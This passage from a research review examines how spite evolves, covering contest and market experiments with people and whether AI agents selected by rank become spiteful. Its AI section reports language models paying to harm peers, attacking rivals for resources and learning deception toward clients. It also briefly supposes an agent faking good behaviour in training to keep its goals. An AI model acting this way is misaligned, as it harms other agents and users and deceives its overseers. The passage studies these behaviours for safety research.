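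Heydon asked whether the paradox persists if two spiteful individuals also harm each other, for instance by fighting. With an extra cost of 1 for such meetings, *a* = 0.1, *N* = 100 and *b* = 26, her formulas imply that selection favours spite only while at most 16 of the 100 individuals are spiteful. Spite can therefore still invade, but selection no longer favours it once it becomes more common. She regards this as a partial solution, because drift can still spread spite to the whole population when *b* is very large.

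All of these models fix the population size, so they don't address an objection from Hamilton. He thought that a population small enough for spite to spread must already be in danger, and that spite would probably drive it extinct. Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, tested this by simulation. Their earlier model of changing populations was deterministic, so it excluded drift. In the new one, each individual reproduces with probability equal to its average payoff plus 0.1, and dies with probability equal to the population size divided by the carrying capacity.

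With *b* = 0.7 and a small cost of 0.01, spite has the advantage in populations of up to 70. A sociable population in an environment with a capacity of 200 levels off at about 162, where spite is at a disadvantage. A spiteful population reproduces so little that it levels off at about 20, which is small enough for spite to keep its advantage.

The simulations began with one to ten individuals of each type and ran for 10,000 generations. At a capacity of 50 or 100, spiteful populations tended to die out, as Hamilton had objected they would. At 200, however, spite regularly took over and lasted if it harmed the spiteful individual only slightly. At 400, the sociable type usually won.

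A conditionally spiteful type, which harms only those unlike itself, did far better. With the same settings, it dominated at least 89 per cent of runs, because its members don't harm each other and the population stays large. This version of the model assumes that individuals can always recognise their own type. When Smead and Forber made recognition depend on signals that any type could send, populations alternated between plain sociability and conditional spite.

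### What people do in experimental markets

Huck and colleagues tested whether people copy others or play best replies, using 120 subjects in Berlin. Each market had four firms and ran for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce, so total output would be 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the Walrasian outcome. The conditions differed only in the information subjects received, and each had six markets.

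| What subjects learned | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Market conditions; rivals' combined output | 82.6 |
| Market conditions; each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Own profit only | 93.6 |
| A rough description of the market; each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing about the market; each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison, because subjects in both conditions had a button that calculated their best reply. Seeing each rival's results raised output from near the Nash level to nearly two thirds of the way to the Walrasian level. The fourth row is closest to Vega-Redondo's prediction, though it excludes one market that a subject flooded almost every round.

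The other two rows are harder to explain by copying. Subjects who saw only their own profits could not copy anyone, yet they produced almost as much as those who could. At an output of 138.9 the price is zero, so the subject who produces least loses least, and copying the most successful subject should have reduced output. Huck and colleagues suspect that these subjects did not understand the situation. The subjects accepted losses in nearly every period, but this does not answer Sano, because a fixed payment each round ensured that nobody could lose money overall.

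Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, used the three-firm market itself, where each firm chose one of five outputs from 20 to 40. The 162 subjects played 60 rounds with new opponents each time and did not know how profits depended on output. In one condition they saw the outputs and profits of their own rivals, in another those of people in the same position in other markets, and in a third both.

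The outcome depends heavily on whom people copy. When a firm raises its output from 30 to 35, its rivals see it earning 875 to their 750 and follow. A firm in another market compares that 875 with its own 900 and keeps its output at 30. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of copying rules, output goes to 40 if people watch their rivals and to 30 if they watch their counterparts in other markets. The same difference is predicted between a pool of three and a very large one, but here it comes entirely from what people can see. Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated players who copied the best four times in five and otherwise chose at random.

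| What subjects saw | Average profit, simulated copiers | Average profit, subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparts in other markets | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 591 | 691 |
| Their own rivals | 205 | 605 |

These are averages over the last 30 rounds. The subjects' profits were in the predicted order, and the differences were statistically significant. But watching rivals instead of counterparts lowered their profits by only 200, compared with 650 for the simulated copiers. The top row is also weaker evidence for the Nash equilibrium than it looks, because subjects who picked among the five outputs at random would also have earned 855.

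Individual choices were more informative. Subjects either copied the most profitable action they had seen or kept their own in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for simulated random play. About a tenth of subjects did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Subjects were more likely to copy when the gap in profits was large.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth list several experiments that confirm Vega-Redondo's prediction and one from 2015 that qualifies it. In the 2015 experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that subjects tend to imitate at first but learn to do otherwise if play goes on long enough. Markets that last 40 or 60 rounds may therefore show only the early phase.

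Another experiment raises doubt about why the prediction succeeds. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that the theorem fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose one of the three firms can produce each unit for 0.1 less than the others. If all produce 40 and this firm drops to 39, it earns 42.9 and the others earn 40, so they copy the cut. Through a series of small enough steps, this firm can lead the market to any common output, and no single output is stable. When they ran such markets in the laboratory, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behavior well. Either people copy in some way that the theorem doesn't describe, or something else helps to keep output high.

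### Telling copying from own-payoff learning

After one firm raises its output from 30 to 35, a rival that copies will also raise its output to 35, while a rival that chooses its own best reply will cut to 27.5. To show which of the two rules subjects follow, an experiment needs subjects who know how the market works and can see each rival's profit, so that they can use either rule.

The second row of the table, from Huck and colleagues' experiment, fits that description. Of its 24 subjects, 16 moved significantly towards their best reply and six towards the output of the most profitable firm, though many also drifted towards the average. This suggests that people who understand the market mostly reason about their own payoff, and that a minority of copiers is enough to push output up.

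It would be more informative to run such markets for several hundred rounds, with new opponents each round to prevent collusion. If output fell back to the Nash level and stayed there, subjects would be learning from their own payoffs, and the outcome that Schaffer's condition predicts would be temporary. If output stayed near the Walrasian level, the next step would be to hide rivals' profits. A drop in output would then point to copying, while continued high output would suggest that subjects ignore their own effect on the price. *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013) adds another check by recording which information subjects look up before they choose. Subjects cannot copy a rival because of its profit if they never looked at that profit.

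## Whether contest experiments show spite

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than selfish players would. Spite that evolved in a small population predicts this, but so do a love of winning and confusion. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to change something that affects only one of them, such as the number of rivals or the value of the prize.

### How much people overspend

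Millner and Pratt ran the first of these experiments in 1989. Subjects met in pairs that changed every period and bid for $8 in a raffle-like contest (*r* = 1), where two selfish players would bid $2 each. The subjects bid significantly more than that on average, and their bids varied widely.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, compared 30 experiments of this type. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the Nash amount, by 10 to 256 per cent. The median excess was 72 per cent, and in some experiments subjects lost money on average. Experimental design explains part of the spread. For two-player contests in which subjects change opponents and have a budget equal to the value of the prize, his regression predicts an excess of about 22 per cent.

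A spite weight affects spending as a larger prize would, so these figures convert directly into weights. An excess of 72 per cent corresponds to a weight of −0.72 on each rival's payoff, which Schaffer's formula gives for a pool of about 2.4 people. The formula can't explain the top of the range, because it never gives a weight beyond −1, which only doubles spending. It can't explain the average losses either. With *r* = 1, players whose spite weight comes from the formula never spend more in total than the prize is worth, because the pool is always at least as large as the contest.

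Overspending also depends on the kind of contest. In an all-pay auction, the highest bid always wins and everybody pays their bid. In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) found that subjects in such auctions typically overbid and lost on average, whether they bid money or time. In rank-order tournaments, where luck also affects the ranking, Sheremeta reports that average effort is close to the level predicted for selfish players. Spite should raise effort there too, because a player who wins the larger prize keeps it from a rival.

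### More rivals

Schaffer's condition predicts that if everyone in the pool competes in one contest of *n* players, spending will exceed the Nash amount by a fraction 1/(*n* − 1), which shrinks as rivals are added. Evolution might instead have given people a fixed weight that they apply in every contest, and then the percentage would be the same at every size. Confusion predicts a rising percentage, because people who choose at random spend the same however many rivals they have, while the Nash amount falls.

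Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues with contests of two, four and nine players. The table compares their results with the three predictions.

| Excess over Nash spending | 2 players | 4 players | 9 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, if the contest is the whole pool | 100% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Fixed spite weight of −0.3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Random choice between zero and the full prize | 100% | 167% | 406% |
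| What subjects did | 30% | 61% | 230% |

The observed percentages imply that, for a prize of 100, subjects spent about 33, 30 and 33 each. Selfish players would have cut their spending from 25 to about 10 as the number of rivals grew, but these subjects hardly reacted, and in the contests of nine each lost more than 20 on average. A spite weight could reproduce the last column only if it reached −2.3, at which a person would give up two units to cost one rival a single unit. None of the evolutionary models produces such a weight in a raffle contest. Across the 30 experiments, the excess over selfish spending also grew with the number of players.

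A cleaner test of Schaffer's condition would keep every contest at two players and change only the size of the group from which opponents come. The closest comparison in the survey is between experiments where the same people face each other every period, so each pair is in effect a pool of two, and experiments where people draw new opponents from a larger group. Small-pool spite should be strongest in the fixed groups, but Sheremeta's estimate has the opposite sign and is far from significant (*p* = 0.65). This is weak evidence against spite, because people who keep meeting can also learn to cooperate by competing less.

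### Mistakes

The usual model of mistakes is the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. When their choices are very noisy, they pick almost at random from the amounts they are allowed to spend. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with four-player contests for a prize of 120, in which some subjects could spend up to 60 and others up to 40.

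Selfish players would spend 22.5 in both versions, and players with the spite of a pool of four would spend 30 in both. Random choice would average 30 under the higher limit and 20 under the lower one. The subjects spent 29.3 and 21.0. The 29.3 fits spite and confusion equally well, but the 21.0 doesn't fit spite, since a player who wanted to spend 30 could still do so. The test isn't decisive, because the lower limit also holds back anyone who would have spent more than 40, for whatever reason, and people with more money may spend more freely. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment with the same main title as the survey, reanalysed the survey's data with a different statistical model. Their results support the mistakes account, but also a pattern in which overspending rises and then falls as subjects have more to spend.

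Mistakes in these contests are cheap and hard to notice. With four players and a prize of 100, a player who spends 37.5 while the others spend the Nash amount of 18.75 earns 2.5 on average, instead of the 6.25 earned by also spending 18.75. Players learn only whether they won each period, so they may take a long time to notice a difference of 3.75.

Wrong guesses about the rival cannot explain overspending in two-player contests, because a selfish player's best reply is never more than a quarter of the prize, whatever the rival does. Nor can the tendency to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With the usual estimate of this bias, two players competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 13 instead of 25. The bias leads to overspending only in larger contests, and even with 15 players it raises each player's spending only from about 6 to 7.

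### The pleasure of winning

Spiteful players and players who enjoy winning for its own sake both behave as though the prize were larger than it is. When the prize is worth nothing, however, a spiteful player has no reason to spend, because winning takes nothing away from the rival, while a player who enjoys winning will still spend something.

In 2010, after 30 periods of contests for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize of zero and told them they would have to pay their bids. More than 40 per cent bid a positive amount, and these subjects tended to have bid more for the real prize (a correlation of 0.31). Some may have bid only because the experimenter seemed to expect it, or because they were confused in both tasks. Still, a negative weight on the rival's earnings does not explain these bids.

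If the pleasure of winning is worth a fixed sum, it should matter most when the prize is small, whereas spite adds the same percentage to every prize. Gu and colleagues mention a 2012 experiment by John Morgan and others in which total spending exceeded the prize particularly often when the prize was small. Subjects also entered contests more often than Nash equilibrium predicts. Spite leads to excess entry in Gu and colleagues' model, but people who enjoy winning would also enter too often.

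In an experiment published in 2014, Subhasish Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Theodore Turocy had four players compete for a prize of 80, with a Nash amount of 15 in every condition. In half the conditions a player's effort determined their chance of winning the whole prize, and in the other half it determined their share. Spiteful players should spend the same under both rules, because their rivals lose the same amount on average. With the spite expected to evolve in a pool of four, each would spend 20. Subjects who shared the prize instead spent closer to 15, differed less from one another, and moved towards the Nash amount over time.

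Sharing the prize removes the thrill of winning, but it also removes luck, which makes it easier for subjects to learn what their effort earns. The result counts against spite as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether enjoyment or confusion explains more of the extra spending. The experiment also varied whether each further unit of effort cost the same as the last or more. Combining rising costs with sharing brought spending even closer to 15. That finding fits spite as well as it fits the other explanations, because if costs rise with the square of effort, the spite of a pool of four raises effort by only 15 per cent instead of 33.

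### Looking for spite itself

Other experimenters measured social preferences or changed the opponent. Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, point out that a taste for fairness could also cause overspending, since someone who hates to fall behind may spend heavily to keep up. Gu and colleagues cite Herrmann and Orzen's evidence as favouring spite over fairness or reciprocity. The distinction is less clear in an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, described by Sheremeta, in which subjects had to work at a real task to win. Subjects who had earlier made spiteful choices worked significantly harder, and so did those who had shown a dislike of inequality.

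Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, varied what subjects knew about each other. Subjects spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents. Learning what others had spent did not change average spending, but it made individuals' spending more similar. In the market experiments, by contrast, seeing rivals' results raised output.

Mago and colleagues explain the overspending with a model in which people value both winning and their lead over the others. According to Sheremeta, an earlier version of the work found a positive value for winning in 51 per cent of subjects and a concern for status in 67 per cent. Both motives raise spending, but so does confusion, so a model that doesn't allow for errors can count them as a desire to win or a concern for status.

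A spiteful player has nobody to harm when the opponent is a computer, so spite should raise bids only against people. In *Rent-seeking and competitive preferences*, Cox (2017) had some subjects compete against a person and others against a computerised player, and average bids did not differ. This is the most direct evidence against spite from any of these experiments, though the treatment affected impulsive and reflective subjects differently, and equal averages can hide opposite effects. Masiliunas and colleagues did find less overspending against computers. But their subjects also knew in advance what the computer would do, which made the contest easier to work out, so the difference may not be due to spite.

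People's readiness to make peace is also evidence against strong spite. When two contestants can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing on the contest. Two players who cared only about their lead would have nothing to agree on, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. In experiments by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and others, subjects often settled by tossing a fair coin even when one of them was stronger. In Konrad and Morath's model, a selfish player twice as strong as its opponent would accept an even split, but one with the level of spite that evolves in a pool of four players would fight.

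### Testing the explanations together

Many of these experiments test one explanation at a time, so they can't show whether two explanations apply to the same people. Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, gave 184 students eight tasks. In the first, pairs competed for $8 and could bid up to $10. The mean bid was $3.62, and 79 per cent of subjects bid more than the Nash equilibrium bid of $2. Subjects earned 38 cents on average, whereas two selfish players would have earned $2 each.

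One of the most common bids was $4, half the prize. Spite in a pool of two predicts this bid, but half is also the obvious number to pick. When Sheremeta asked university seminar audiences a similar question with a prize of $100, professors very often answered $50.

The other tasks measured possible causes:

- Subjects who answered more questions about the rules correctly bid less.
- Each subject also guessed the opponent's bid. Given these guesses, 91 per cent of bids were above the best reply.
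- Subjects chose between $3 for each of two people and unequal amounts. Those who gave up some of the total in order to be ahead made higher bids.
- Subjects also bid for a prize of zero, and the results again suggested that they valued winning itself.
- Three puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, known as the Cognitive Reflection Test, measured impulsivity. One asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. (The ball costs five cents.)

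Most of these measures helped to explain the bids when taken separately, but only impulsivity remained significant when Sheremeta analysed them together. Breaban and colleagues found partial support in their auctions, where subjects with higher scores on the same test made better decisions when bidding money but not when bidding time.

This doesn't show that competitive people overbid only because they are impulsive. Impulsivity was correlated with competitive choices, the value of winning and cognitive ability, and a regression tends to attribute the effect to whichever correlated cause is measured best. Impulsive people may also act on a wish to beat others before working out what it will cost.

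### Paying to harm outside contests

If spite explained the median excess of 72 per cent, people would also harm others when there is no prize to win. Someone with a weight of −0.72 would pay one unit of their own money to destroy more than 1.4 units of another person's.

Earlier "money-burning" experiments found that between 10 and 40 per cent of people destroyed a stranger's earnings. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* lists reasons to distrust these rates. In several experiments, subjects could destroy money at no cost to themselves. In many, the only alternative was to do nothing, so subjects may have destroyed money out of boredom. Journals are also less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Other experiments found that subjects were more inclined to destroy the money of people who had earned a lot more than they had, especially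 if luck or cheating could explain the gap. That looks more like resentment of unfairness than a fixed weight on other people's payoffs.

In the online study, 346 participants first earned points in a game and then used a slider to raise or lower the score of an anonymous partner, who could not respond. Each point they gave up changed the partner's score by three points, up to a change of 30. Participants did not know that the partner was a computer program. Before choosing, most of them read invented reports that either the majority of earlier participants or the highest earner had helped their partners, harmed them or left them alone.

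Participants tended towards altruism overall. Those who read about spite were less generous than those who read about altruism, and it made no difference whether the example came from the majority or the highest earner. In an unplanned analysis, participants who had earned more tended to be less altruistic.

Participants had to give up one point to remove three from their partner, which is worthwhile only for someone with a spite weight more negative than −⅓. Schaffer's formula gives such a weight only for a pool of two or three, and a person shaped by a pool of four would be indifferent. The study is therefore poor evidence against mild spite, but it is hard to reconcile with a typical weight of −0.72, which would have led participants to remove as many points as they could. The stakes were also low (about 65 cents each), and people may well feel differently about a rival than about a stranger.

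### From present motives to evolved ones

An experiment can measure how much a person will pay to harm a rival, but it is much harder to infer from this what selection favoured, partly because nobody knows the pool size that would have mattered. A 10 per cent excess fits a pool of 11 and a 100 per cent excess fits a pool of two, so almost any single figure can be matched to some pool size after the fact. Patterns are harder to match this way, so the contests of two, four and nine players are more informative than the median of 72 per cent.

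The failure of that pattern counts against the idea that people adjust their spite to the number of competitors they face, as Schaffer's formula would. It doesn't rule out a weak, fixed level of spite that confusion hides in the laboratory. Overspending could also have an evolutionary origin even though impulsivity is important, because an evolved urge to beat rivals might well be a quick feeling that reflection can override. But in the online study, a sentence about what others did changed how people treated strangers, so some differences between people may be learned.

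Experiments on other species offer some help, because animals don't share human culture. The online study's review describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more food, however it got it. Even in these cases, the animal may gain later if the partner learns to be wary.

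Experimenters could also vary the scale of competition directly, for instance by paying subjects according to their rank in a group of three or a group of 30. But harming a rival would earn more in the smaller group, so selfish subjects would do it more too. To distinguish spite from self-interest, experimenters would have to make the competition feel local without changing anyone's pay.

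## Whether AI agents selected against a few rivals would become spiteful

Developers improve AI agents by letting them act, scoring the results and keeping what scores well. This is close enough to natural selection for the models of spite to apply, but much depends on how the developer uses the scores.

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever raised its own score, so an agent trained against a given set of opponents learns a best reply to them. Training discourages it from giving up one point to take ten from an opponent, however few opponents there are, because its own score falls. A developer can also run several agents, keep or copy the ones that score highest and discard the rest. An agent then survives by outscoring the others, which it can do by lowering their scores.

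### A pool of four

Suppose each agent in a pool plays every other agent once and would normally finish with 100 points. One agent gives up 1 point in each game to make its opponent lose 4.

| Pool size | Score of the harmful agent | Score of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97 | 96 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 |
| 10 | 91 | 96 |
| 50 | 51 | 96 |

The harmful agent comes first in the pool of four, and the developer copies it, but it comes last in the pool of ten. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own score would remove the harmful behavior from every pool, because the agent always finishes below 100. In a pool of four, harming a rival gives an agent an advantage when the rival loses more than three times what the agent loses, which corresponds to the weight of −1/3 in Schaffer's formula.

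The result is less clear when the agent harms only one of its three rivals, making the scores 99, 96, 100 and 100. A developer who discards the lowest scorer removes the victim, but one who copies only the highest scorer does not copy the aggressor. In practice, luck also affects scores. Adding a point to everybody's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so an agent's gain from one extra point must equal its loss when all three rivals get one. If the rivals are equally strong, each accounts for a third of that loss, and the weight on each rival's score is again −1/3 for small changes.

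If rivals differ in strength, the number that matter can be smaller than the size of the pool. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that when only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, their games against each other are effectively zero-sum. A large pool also gives little protection against acts that harm everyone at once. An agent that loses 1 point by damaging a resource shared by 100 agents gets ahead if each of the others loses more than 1.

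### Where real procedures fall

| Procedure | What decides which behaviour spreads | Spite from a small pool |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play: an agent trains against copies of itself | Its own score | None |
| League training: an agent trains against past versions and specialist opponents | Its own win rate | None |
| Population-based training: agents learn side by side, and weaker ones copy stronger ones | Scores across the population | Yes, if the agents play one another |
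| Leaderboard of separate tests | Rank | None, unless an entrant can lower another's score |
| Round-robin tournament | Rank among the agents played | Yes |
| Evolutionary search over prompts or agents | Scores of the candidates | Only if candidates can harm one another |

Self-play and league training can still reward harm if the game is zero-sum, because an agent's gain is then its opponent's loss, and the score cannot show which of the two the agent wants. Zero-sum training is becoming more common for language models, the systems behind chatbots. For example, *GameSmith* (2026) scales it up with synthesised games.

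A score can also be relative without rewarding spite. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt at a task relative to the average of a batch of attempts. If the attempts in a batch never meet, none can lower the others' scores. But if a developer compared the two players of one game with each other, each would be in a pool of two and could gain by lowering the other's score.

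Population-based training is closest to the models. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, trained 50 agents that met in groups of five to collect apples. Each agent learned how to act by reinforcement, while a slower evolutionary process changed its rewards, including how they depended on other players' scores. This is nearly the indirect evolution of Güth and Yaari. An agent could also "tag" another, losing 1 point itself and taking 50 from the target.

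By Schaffer's formula, selection in a pool of 50 favors harming a rival if the victim loses more than 49 times as much as the agent doing the harm. A tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim, so it just meets this condition and puts the tagger about 0.02 points ahead of the average. With 52 agents it would have failed. Wang and colleagues were trying to evolve altruism, however, and in their main design they scored each set of motives by the total earned by all five players, so a tag counted as a loss of 51 points.

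Oesterheld's remedy for tournaments also keeps agents from playing against their rivals. He would split the entrants into two groups, let each agent play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. Harming an opponent then couldn't improve an agent's rank. The rankings would be based on less information, since each of 40 entrants would face about 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders might also merge the two rankings, which would bring back the incentive to harm opponents.

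### Rivals that learn

An agent can benefit from visible spite if its rivals back down in response. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so its training doesn't reward it for changing the opponent's later behavior. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a training method that does. One language model, the "shaper", plays a rival that keeps learning, and the developer updates the shaper only after the rival has updated several times. One of the games is Chicken, where a player does well if its opponent learns to give way, so a shaper could benefit from a reputation for aggression without caring about the opponent's losses.

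But selection among learners doesn't always favour harm. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) found that, in simulations of most classical two-player repeated games, selfish learning was unstable and selection favoured learning rules with some concern for others.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton name four ways that training might produce spite. They define spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least in some circumstances.

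AI agents may become spiteful in four ways, two of which correspond to Schaffer's and Bester and Güth's models. Spite may work as a commitment that makes other agents give way, or it may directly help an agent outscore its rivals, as when a developer keeps whichever agent in a group scores highest. The other two ways fall outside those models: an AI system may copy spite from people it learns to imitate, or it may learn something useful in training and carry it so far that it becomes spiteful.

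Their example of the last route is punishment. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection for ever. No agent defects, so none punishes, and training never corrects the severity of the threat. An agent might finish training ready to do enormous harm, without ever having had reason to do it.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing zero-sum games when other tasks can teach the same skills, removing games with strategic substitutes, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of the human examples. They acknowledge that a less spiteful system might get worse deals from its competitors, but expect this to be a small effect because competitors may not know how spiteful it is. The post contains an argument and a research plan but no experiments.

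### What experiments have found

No published study appears to show AI agents becoming spiteful because their training pool was small. The closest experiments test only parts of this process, and most measure selfishness or deception rather than whether agents give up some of their own payoff to hurt others.

Reinforcement learning experiments mostly agree with the best-reply prediction. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models from several families by self-play in games where selfishness hurts the group, and all of them learned to play greedily in every game. In one game, agents learned to bid the highest for every item, including items that were worth more to the other player. Either a spiteful agent or a selfish one would do this if high bids didn't reduce its own payoff. Harming others at a loss to oneself tends to disappear under this kind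 of training. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), agents in populations of 30 began by firing a punishment beam at each other so often that their scores were negative, but they quickly learned to stop.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population had 20 agents that did five-digit arithmetic for 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors.

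When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When agents were charged only for the length of their output, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. The agents knew nothing of the payment rules and got no feedback. Selection can therefore spread a harmful trait that nobody rewarded if it is linked to a rewarded one. It can also act fast: in eight of the ten runs where agents were charged for output, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. But the agents never interacted, so the experiment couldn't have produced spite.

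In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. They had the strategies play each other and copied them in proportion to their total payoffs. With the basic prompt, two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each per round. When an aggressive strategy played a cooperative one, the aggressive strategy earned 2.09 and its partner earned 1.55.

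The aggressive strategy thus gives up 0.91 to reduce its partner's payoff by 1.45, about 1.6 times as much. That is enough for an aggressive newcomer to get ahead in a pool of two but not in a pool of three. If these were the only two strategies in a large population, the aggressive one would do better only once it made up about 78 per cent of the population. The strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. This habit would suit selection by rank, but it came from the model, not from any selection in the experiment.

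Other studies find that competition makes agents behave worse, but towards their audiences or clients rather than their rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win over customers, voters or social media users increased harmful behaviour in nine of ten cases, and in one of them disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested six models in 50 bidding scenarios and found that agents which rewrote their own strategies came to rely on deception. Deceiving a client to win a contract is selfish rather than spiteful, because the bidder gains the contract.

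### Costly harm between language models

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring spite. Eight models chose among options that gave points to themselves and to another model, with 896 conversations for each of three sets of options. In one set, the first option gave the chooser 5 points and the peer 7, and the second gave them 4 and 2. Selfish and altruistic agents would both take the first. Choosing the second means giving up 1 point to take 5 from the peer, which requires a weight below −1/5 on the peer's points.

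Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small consistently took the second option. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral's model as cooperative because its explanations appealed to fairness, but its choice lowered the peer's score by five times as much as its own. The remaining options lowered both scores equally, so only an agent with a weight below −1 would prefer them. Qwen's model did give up four points to reduce the peer's score after learning that the peer had chosen aggressively.

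These choices fit the weight of −1/3 from a pool of four, but also any other weight between −1/5 and −1. More importantly, the instructions presented the task as an evaluation alongside one other model, and later turns showed each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model whose only goal was to do well in a two-player competition would choose the same way. One of the study's summary measures is also misleading. It is meant to measure how much a model puts itself first, but it rises when the model gives up points.

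Small changes in wording can affect an agent's behaviour more than the stakes do. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. The five other models never attacked. These attacks look selfish rather than spiteful, since the attacker was after the victim's energy.

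In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), four models debated each other. They became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when the prompt stressed competition, but hardly seemed competitive without it. A prompt can therefore bring out hostility in a group of four without any selection. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes an agent told to care about its own survival and reproduction. It attacked another agent of its own type because it saw that agent as a competitor for the same niche, and a coalition of more cooperative agents later killed the attacker. This is one case, but the agent's reasoning resembles the logic of local competition.

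Other findings point away from spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' choices in games to estimate how much weight they put on a partner's payoff, and found almost none, positive or negative. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate in non-zero-sum games played over several rounds. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, but none covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

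### Reasons for doubt

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing before anyone selects them against rivals. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions when they had to fight for survival, but agents never attacked when all survived and competed to reproduce. A model of local competition would predict harm in the second case too, since a rival's failure leaves more mates for the others. The study attributes all the behaviour to pretraining, so a few rounds of selection might only change how often a model acts on habits it already has. Those habits could include spite, because human writing contains plenty of revenge and rivalry.

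It is also unclear what an agent selected by rank would learn. It might come to dislike other agents' success, or it might learn to win whenever somebody is ranking it. Both agents would do the same harm inside the pool, but only the first would give up some of its own payoff to harm a stranger when nobody was ranking it. DiGiovanni and colleagues' work on complexity costs gives some reason to expect a general disposition, since a single spite weight can guide behavior in many games. However, a rule of doing whatever wins is just as general.

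Later training may then remove or hide the disposition, since developers usually fine-tune a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Macé and colleagues say they don't know whether motives formed early in training shape an agent's final goals. If early motives don't, a spiteful phase might leave no trace. If they do, an agent that understood its training might behave well during it to protect goals it already had.

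### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest test would start many populations from the same model and vary the number of agents that selection compares, say 2, 4, 10 and 50. Agents would always play in pairs, so only the size of the pool would change, and in every game each agent could give up some of its own score to reduce the other's. Selection would keep the highest-ranked agents in some populations and every agent above a fixed score in others. A third set of populations would lose agents at random, as in one of Pilgrim and colleagues' conditions, to show what changes without selection. Oesterheld's two groups would make a useful fourth condition, because agents would be ranked only against agents they could not harm.

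The surviving agents should then be tested outside the pool. Each would meet strangers once, anonymously and with no ranking, and could give up 1 point to remove 2, 4, 12 or 60 from the other. An agent with the weight that Schaffer's formula predicts for its pool would accept all four offers if it came from a pool of two, the last three from a pool of four, the last two from a pool of ten and only the last from a pool of 50. Agents selected on a fixed score should refuse them all.

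A range of prices matters because existing tests can miss mild spite. A common test is the social value orientation scale, which *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses with language models. The scale converts six choices about dividing money into an angle and classes anyone below −12.04° as competitive. On its standard choices, an agent with a weight of −1/3 would score about −7.8° and be classed as an individualist. To count as competitive, an agent would need a weight more negative than about −0.43. Schaffer's formula gives such weights for pools of two or three.

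If agents from small pools harm their rivals but not strangers, they have learned what the ranking rewards. If they harm strangers too, and agents from smaller pools accept more of the offers, selection has given them spiteful preferences. Repeating the offers after ordinary fine-tuning would show whether those preferences last.
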